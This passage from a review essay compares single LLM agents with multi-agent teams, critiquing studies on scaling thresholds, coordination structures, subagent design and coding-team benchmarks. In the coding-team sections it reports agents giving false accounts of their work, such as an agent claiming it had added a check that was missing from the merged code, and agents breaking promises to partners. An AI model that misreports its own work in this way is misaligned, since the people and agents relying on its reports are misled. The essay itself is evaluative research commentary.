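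The step limits also seem to have differed. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum number of steps and gave single agents proportionally more. But their implementation notes list a limit of 10 steps for a single agent, 27 for the agents in a decentralised team and 45 for the workers in a centralised one. Single agents used 7 turns on average, so the limit probably didn't affect a typical task, but it may have cut off the longest ones.

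These differences all favour the teams, so their losses are more convincing than their gains. A team that fails at crafting with three times the tokens would be unlikely to do better with fewer, but the 80.8% gain on financial questions may come partly from having more searches.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of turns a team of n agents takes, 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724. It predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and they conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for reasoning. But they fitted the formula to teams of one, three or four agents, so its predictions for larger teams are extrapolations. When they tested teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

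### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts the score of each combination from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and measures such as overhead. One term multiplies the single agent's score by the logarithm of the number of agents. Its coefficient is negative, so the better a single agent does, the less additional agents help. The equation predicts that additional agents make no difference when the single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, and lower the score when it solves more.

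Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases on the software and command-line benchmarks. This matches 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark if only the best of the four team structures is counted for each pair. The exception is GPT-5, which fixed 13 of 20 bugs alone and 14 in a decentralised team.

Picking the best of four teams gives teams four chances to beat the single agent, so a narrow win is weak evidence that teams do better. In three of the nine pairs below the threshold, the best team solved only one more task out of 20. On command-line tasks, the average score of the four teams was higher than the single agent's for three of the six models below the threshold and lower for the other three. The results above the threshold are stronger evidence, because even the best of four teams usually failed to beat the single agent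 there.

A single agent's score also doesn't indicate whether a team can divide the task. Single agents scored 0.349 on financial analysis and 0.344 on command-line tasks, yet centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents on the first and 19.2% lower on the second. OpenAI's models averaged 0.465 alone on the financial questions, just above the threshold, and still improved to 0.79 in centralised teams.

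The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears from the 94% figure. Results on the same benchmark are correlated, so 260 results provide much less information than 260 independent ones would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term the threshold is based on was no longer significant (p = 0.105). They say the threshold is their most robust finding, but the term that stayed significant (p = 0.004) is the single agent's score by itself. Its coefficient is positive, which mainly shows that scores are higher on tasks that are easier for a single agent.

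The journal article calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The rule suggests testing a single agent first and building a team only if the agent fails often and the task divides into separate parts. A small test gives only a rough estimate. An agent that solves 9 of 20 tasks scores 45%, but its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 65%. Narrowing that range to 10 points either way takes about 100 tasks.

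### Error amplification

In the January 2026 blog post announcing the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and Xin Liu wrote that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams amplified them 4.4 times because the orchestrator checks the workers' results. They defined amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and presented the choice of structure as a safety feature.

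Single agents failed on 53% of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often, let alone 17 times. By the success rates in the table, independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams 1.01 times. The revised preprint separates this ratio from the larger figure, which measures the extra work that coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues estimate that figure from the tokens in the run records. It is a strange measure for independent teams, whose members don't coordinate and for which the same paper lists a coordination failure rate of 0%.

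Amplification also did not help predict scores, either by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its combination with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.030 after allowing for similar results within a benchmark), but not after correcting for testing many terms. Part of the difficulty is that Kim and colleagues measured one amplification value and one overhead value for each structure and used them for every benchmark. With only five distinct values of each, the equation is unlikely to separate the effect of errors from that of overhead.

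Their classification of errors gives better evidence that checking helps. The rate of omissions, in which an agent fails to use a fact that has already come up, was 8.3% in centralised teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Coordination failures were most common in hybrid teams, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams. But centralised teams solved tasks only about as often overall as single agents, despite making fewer errors of this kind.

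### How well the equation predicts

The first version of the study covered four benchmarks and 180 combinations, and its equation explained 51% of the variation in scores not used to fit it. With six benchmarks, this fell to 37%. An equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the 16 additional terms for coordination add about one percentage point, far less than the variation between one test of the equation and the next.

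The equation does better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five structures for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a method based on the model's ability alone. But these combinations came from the same benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used to fit the equation. They also tested it on the web-browsing questions with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For all three it ranked hybrid teams first, with a predicted score of 0.56. Hybrid teams actually scored 0.39 to 0.44, and centralised or decentralised teams did best, at 0.48 to 0.50.

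The simple threshold predicted the results of this test better than the full equation did. GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 alone, and its best team gained 6.7%. The two Gemini models scored 0.36 and 0.34 alone, and their best teams gained 38.9% and 41.2%.

The two versions of the study also give different impressions of the future of multi-agent systems. The blog post concluded that smarter models would speed up the need for them, while the journal title says that capable models can outgrow them. The results fit both claims, because whether a task passes the 45% threshold, above which a team adds little, depends on the task as well as the model. A better model lifts more of today's tasks above the threshold, but people also give better models harder tasks.

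Most of the models date from 2025, and current ones would probably pass the threshold on several of these benchmarks. The tasks are also short. An agent that finishes in seven turns doesn't come close to filling its context, so it lacks the main reason to use subagents. The study therefore provides little evidence about projects as long as the thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where no single context could hold the work.

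### Between central and distributed planning

Kim and colleagues compared a few fixed structures. In October 2026, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, varied how much a central planner leaves to others, in 15 steps. They used five agents running on the open model Qwen3-Next-80B and had two ways of handling a task:

- In the centralised branch, one agent plans, picks workers, reviews their results and replans if necessary.
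- In the decentralised branch, the agent that currently holds the task does it, splits it or forwards it to another agent.

The setting d runs from 0 to 1. The whole task goes to the centralised branch at d = 0 and to the decentralised branch at d = 1. In between, a coordinator splits the task, sends each piece at random to one of the branches and combines the results. Up to d = 0.5, the pieces are small and each has a probability of 2d of going to the decentralised branch. Above 0.5, the pieces are larger and the probability is 2d − 1. For example, each piece has a 40% chance of going to the decentralised branch at both d = 0.2 and d = 0.7, but the pieces are larger at d = 0.7.

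The table shows average accuracy on five sets of reasoning questions. Agents started with experience from practising on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, except in one test with MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects.

| Questions | d = 0 | Best setting in between | d = 1 | Share of pieces decentralised at the best setting in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.217 | 0.887 | 0.953 | About 100% |
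| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.619 | 0.667 | 0.481 | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.662 | 0.856 | 0.841 | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 0.705 | 0.848 | 0.643 | 50% or about 0% (tied) |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 0.558 | 0.730 | 0.554 | About 0% |
| SMFR | 0.243 | 0.411 | 0.042 | About 0% |

An intermediate setting beat both extremes in five of the six cases, but the last column shows that these results don't support mixing central and distributed planning. In three of the five, the best setting sent practically every piece to the same branch, and in a fourth, a setting that did so tied for first. Only AIME did best with a real mixture, and its lead over an almost purely centralised setting was less than one percentage point, well within the differences between repeated runs.

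The intermediate settings all use a coordinator that splits the task and combines the results. On BBH, accuracy rose from 0.217 at d = 0 to 0.750 at d = 0.0001, even though almost every piece still went to the centralised branch. The splitting may have helped, or the final step may have put answers into a form that the scoring program could read. Peng and colleagues say that their results don't show that mixing the branches causes the gains, and that they could not isolate the effect of splitting.

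Increasing d also does not steadily reduce central planning. At d = 0.5, every piece goes to the decentralised branch, but a central coordinator has already decided what the pieces are. At 0.5001, almost every piece goes back to the centralised branch. The researchers did not list tokens among the things they kept equal, so some of the advantage may come from extra computing.

In every case, though, accuracy varied more between runs with large pieces than with small ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 4.0. A larger piece leaves the receiving agents more to decide, so small early differences can lead to different answers.

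### Folding subagents back into one agent

Companies that build agents have often done the opposite, starting with a team and asking later whether they need it. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026), Diane Sarkis advises them to merge many of their subagents into the main agent. The designs she criticises often copy a company's organisation chart. Each department builds a subagent for its own area, such as billing or returns, and a router or orchestrator passes each customer's request to one of them.

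She recommends a single agent with "skills", sets of instructions that the agent loads only when it needs them. Suppose ten departments each have 3,000 tokens of rules. One agent with all the rules in its instructions carries 30,000 tokens on every call, most of them irrelevant to the customer. Ten subagents carry 3,000 tokens each, but a customer who wants a refund for a late parcel needs both the shipping and the returns rules, so one subagent has to hand the case to another. A single agent with skills loads both sets of rules, 6,000 tokens in total, and keeps the whole conversation in its context.

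In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, this design frequently gave better results than both alternatives, and often cost less and ran faster. One company found that a dozen specialist subagents slowed replies and made it hard to give customers a consistent experience. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), KIberblick's German summary of the advice, reports that another company measured about twice the speed with a single agent. The summary also describes an organisational problem in which each department tests its own subagent but nobody measures whether customers get the right answer.

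This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The companies are anonymous, Anthropic gives few figures, and a redesigned system may improve just because someone cleaned up its instructions. But the advice fits the results of Kim and colleagues, because a typical customer request is short, its steps depend on one another, and a good model can usually handle it alone.

Sarkis would keep subagents when an agent's work measurably suffers because its context is too full, when several tasks can run in parallel in contexts that the system discards afterwards, and when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. She also considers subagents useful for checking results and limiting what each part of a system may access.

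The advice about tools seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, who argue that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools. Their evidence is mixed, however. The effect was not significant under the stricter test (p = 0.205), and decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, which had the most tools. Sarkis's first remedy also keeps a single agent and gives it tool search, so that it looks up the tools it needs instead of reading every tool's description at the start.

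## Speed, messages and overwritten work in coding teams

A team that solves no more tasks than a single agent can still be useful if it finishes sooner. Several experiments have measured team speed on software tasks, because tests can check whether the combined result works. The time a team can save depends first on how much of the work its members can do in parallel.

### The limit on speed

Suppose a job consists of 20 one-minute subtasks. Two must be done first, one after the other, and the other 18 can run at the same time. One agent needs 20 minutes. Five agents need 2 minutes for the first part and 18/5 = 3.6 minutes for the rest, so they finish 3.57 times as fast. No team can be more than 10 times as fast, because the first part always takes 2 minutes.

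Gene Amdahl made this argument about computer processors in 1967. If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is the number of agents, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the work that can run in parallel | Five agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.57 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The formula leaves out coordination cost, so real teams should do worse.

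### Assigned and claimed subtasks

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues compared these limits with the results of teams of one to five agents. The jobs were a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing graphics, each divided into 20 subtasks. Each subtask was one Python function with an exact specification and ready-made tests. Either 2, 10 or 16 of the subtasks formed a chain, with each function using the one before, and the rest were independent. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

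The agents worked in rounds. In each round, all the agents saw the task list and replied simultaneously with messages, code or both. In one experiment, a program assigned all the subtasks before the agents started, while in the other the agents claimed subtasks themselves.

| | Assigned in advance | Claimed by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median test failures during a run | 4 | 19 |
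| Median wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |
| Repeat runs after a team ran out of rounds | 0 | 91 |

A speed-up of 0.88 means the team was slower than one agent. If one agent takes 20 minutes, the median team takes about 15 minutes with assigned subtasks and 23 minutes when its agents claim their own. As Amdahl's law predicts, teams gained most on the jobs with the fewest dependencies and almost nothing on those with the longest dependency chains.

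The law's figures are too low as limits for these jobs. The formula assumes that nothing else happens during the serial part, but one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote the independent functions. If all subtasks take equally long, five agents could finish the three jobs 5, 2 and 1.25 times as fast as one agent, compared with the law's 3.57, 1.67 and 1.19.

The measured speeds are less certain because agents reported their own subtasks as done, and nobody checked that the tests passed. The researchers also repeated runs that ran out of rounds and dropped those that kept failing. Only self-claiming teams had such runs, so their true median is probably below 0.88.

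### Three kinds of conflict

Mieczkowski and colleagues counted three kinds of conflict in the self-claiming teams:

- **Simultaneous writes.** Two or more agents write the same file in the same round, and one version silently replaces the other.
- **Rewrites.** An agent replaces a file that a teammate finished in an earlier round.
- **Work out of order.** An agent starts a function before another agent has finished the functions it depends on.

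In one Gemini run, all three agents claimed the first subtask, a function to format numbers, in the first round. One agent planned to round to two decimal places and another to three, while the third did not mention rounding. Each agent's claim was reasonable, because the task list they shared showed the subtask as free. The repository locked a file only while an agent was writing to it, so a second agent could probably replace the file straight afterwards.

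### Messages and idle rounds

Self-claiming teams sent more messages, and the number grew with team size. They also had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens but finished nothing. In one run, a Claude agent sent the same message 13 rounds in a row, reporting that it had written the code for subtasks 6 to 16 but was still blocked on subtask 5. The message seems to have named the sender as the agent responsible for subtask 5.

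Agents still sent unproductive messages after the work was assigned. In a Gemini run where one agent held all the remaining subtasks, 45% of the replies achieved nothing. The other agent repeatedly offered to help and congratulated its teammate on each finished function.

Idle agents use many tokens because each one rereads its growing conversation in every round. On the jobs with the longest chains, teams with assigned subtasks used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. No team had more than five members, so on average each member used more tokens than a single agent used for the whole job. A planner that could dismiss workers with nothing to do would avoid much of this extra token use.

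Across all the jobs, token use rose roughly in proportion to speed when subtasks were assigned. When agents claimed their own subtasks, token use rose with the number of agents but speed did not.

### Slow workers

A clear advantage of self-claiming is that a slow agent delays the job less, because faster agents take on more of the work. Suppose four agents share 20 independent subtasks. Three agents need one minute per subtask and the fourth needs three. If each agent has five assigned subtasks, the slow one finishes after 15 minutes. If each agent claims a new subtask whenever it is free, the three fast agents do 18 between them, the slow one does two, and the job takes 6 minutes.

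In the experiment, this advantage was about 1.2 seconds per round, the difference between the two median waits, and it was too small to make up for the conflicts. Some of the waiting in assigned teams also came from how the work was divided. The median wait was 3.91 seconds on jobs with ten-step chains and 1.73 seconds on the most parallel jobs, probably because the agent with the chain was still writing code when the others had little left to do.

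Another remedy, used by engineers who run computations on many machines, is to start second copies of the few late jobs on other machines and take whichever result arrives first. This uses extra computing but doesn't require the workers to negotiate.

A planner that waits for every worker can run out of time before it assembles their work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a run in which Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing genetic sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent gave 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them. It assumed that a subagent would time out after two hours, longer than the whole run. Two subagents reported back before the time limit cut off the other 18. The main agent never assembled or tested the result, and the submitted program passed 92 of 440 tests.

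### A plan that cost nothing

Mieczkowski and colleagues call their assigned teams centralised, but no agent in them did any planning. The researchers had already divided the job, specified every function and listed every dependency, so a program could sort the subtasks by dependency, give each chain to one agent and assign the rest in turn. Because the teams were given a correct plan, the figures leave out the resources an agent would use to make one and the mistakes it would make.

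The medians give a rough idea of how long a real planner could take. An assigned team takes 1/1.36 = 74% of a single agent's time, and a self-claiming team takes 1/0.88 = 114%. If the other agents can't start until the plan is ready, planning could take up to 26% of a single agent's time before the assigned team became as slow as one agent, and up to 40% before it became as slow as the self-claiming team.

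Li and colleagues tested three products in which a main agent makes the plan: Codex (running on GPT-5.4), Claude Code (on Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (on Kimi K3). They ran each product on 354 coding tasks from five benchmarks, once with subagents and once without. The average run took longer with subagents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark, and the products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens with subagents. A product solved the task both ways in 366 cases, and the run with subagents was faster in 102 of them.

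The researchers also read all 1,062 runs with subagents and found 804 coordination faults in 650 of them. The most common fault, with 213 cases, was agents writing to the same place at the same time. In 120 of these, they overwrote part of the finished product. In another 154 cases, the main agent started so many subagents that too little of the budget remained for essential work. In 16, it left a necessary part of the work unassigned. In one of these, it divided a software package's parsers, documentation and examples among five subagents but left out the core module.

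Teams with a planner can therefore have conflicts over files too, although the experiment with assigned subtasks might suggest otherwise. The assigned teams in that experiment avoided conflicts because each function had its own file and its own author. A real planner has to find such a division, and in many programs the natural parts overlap.

Subagents did better on larger tasks. Four of the benchmarks involve long tasks. On the one with the smallest programs, the share of tests passed was 8.3 percentage points lower with subagents than without them, averaged over the three products. On the one with the largest programs, it was 4.3 points higher.

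### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench*, by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, measures how much more pairs of peer agents struggle when their parts of the work overlap. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) brought the results to a wider audience in June 2026 with its article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*.

Each of the 652 tasks consists of two features to add to the same version of a real software library. The features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code. Each agent sees only its own feature, works on its own copy of the code and can message its partner at any time. When both have stopped, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

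| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

Each agent in a pair could take up to 100 actions, so the pairs did not fail for lack of effort. The tasks can also be solved cooperatively. According to the abstract of the *CooperBench* version presented at a conference in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

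In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of this fall would happen without coordination problems if each new agent brought another feature that had to work. At the two-agent rate, each feature succeeds about 83% of the time, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four, well above the observed rates.

#### What the messages achieved

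Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but being able to message each other did not improve the pairs' success rate. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of the tasks with or without messages. Averaged over the five models, the success rate was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without.

Messages helped agents keep their edits apart. After an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of the tasks with messages and 13.9% without. When an ordinary merge failed, the scoring program tried keeping both agents' changes, then used a small model to repair trivial conflicts, and these steps closed the gap. Messages may therefore help more when a team's tools don't repair such conflicts automatically.

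Pairs of agents that began with a plan had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also named files and line numbers more often. Planning may not have caused the difference in conflicts, because the pairs that planned early may have had easier tasks, although the pattern held at most levels of difficulty.

The agents talked much less about what the code should do. In one task, each agent had to add an option to the same function for grouping items. They exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. One of these options was supposed to ignore capitalisation by default. The second agent reported the opposite default, and neither agent noticed the error.

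Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely and sorted them by cause:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents did not exchange the information they needed, for example because one left a direct question unanswered.

In one example of the first cause, which Stanford HAI also reports, agent A warned agent B not to add A's code to B's copy because the two versions would conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's part. The merged program kept B's version, which had an error that A's version did not, and the tests failed.

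Promises were hard to rely on because neither agent could see the other's copy of the code. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain the check. In Levesque and colleagues' terms, the partner had no way to turn that report into a justified shared belief.

### What changes with newer models

CooperBench (2026) gives results from the benchmark team's May 2026 rerun with GPT-5.5. The rerun tested one agent, two equal agents that shared code through Git, and a team in which one agent led the other and both used a shared task list and notes.

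| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equals | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and member | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

With GPT-5.5, the gap between one agent and two working as equals was 5 points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. The smaller gap can't be attributed to the newer model alone, because the agents also ran in a different program and could see each other's code. On a subset of about 50 tasks, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents passed 50% in Codex and 42% in another agent program.

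A real lead also added time in this rerun. The member finished its feature after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead then worked for about as long again to combine the two features and test them. This extra work raised the team's success rate above that of a single agent but made the team slower. The task list and shared notes also helped. The full team passed 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the shared notes.

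In a small follow-up, also with GPT-5.5, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) compared working in parallel with working in turn. In 7 of 28 pairs of features, parallel work broke something that a single agent got right. This never happened when the second agent started from the first one's finished code. The second agent could still break the first one's feature in ways that a single agent also might, so *CooperAgents* tried having the first agent write a small test that the second had to keep passing. This raised the number of tasks solved from 5 to 8 on 14 tasks where such damage was common, but lowered it from 9 to 8 on 14 others without the problem. A test that an agent can run is a better basis for relying on its partner's work than a message, but writing and running the test takes time.

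Strong models also seem to cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning physical tasks together, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well in teams of four as in pairs, while weaker models did worse.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) provide the evidence on the newest models in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* They asked Codex to rebuild 30 complete programs, with and without permission to start subagents, and scored each result by the share of hidden tests it passed.

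| Model | Score alone | Score with subagents | Time alone | Time with subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 39 min | 40 min | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 18 min | 24 min | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 61 min | 52 min | 2.6 times |

Subagents no longer made the results worse on average, but they added little. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same arrangement on the same task differed by about 7 points, more than the average gain from subagents. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single program. On 16 hard tasks, the average gain fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, as single agents worked longer and checked more before they stopped.

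Only one set of tasks showed a substantial saving of time. When GPT-5.6 Sol built 30 Python libraries from written descriptions, the average run took 27 minutes without subagents and 19 minutes with them, but the runs with subagents cost 3.8 times as much. The tests for these libraries check each module separately, so a module can pass as soon as a subagent finishes it. In a separate set of tasks, which required 30 complete programs, no tests pass until the file that joins the modules together is written. The main agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes with subagents and 9.0 minutes alone.
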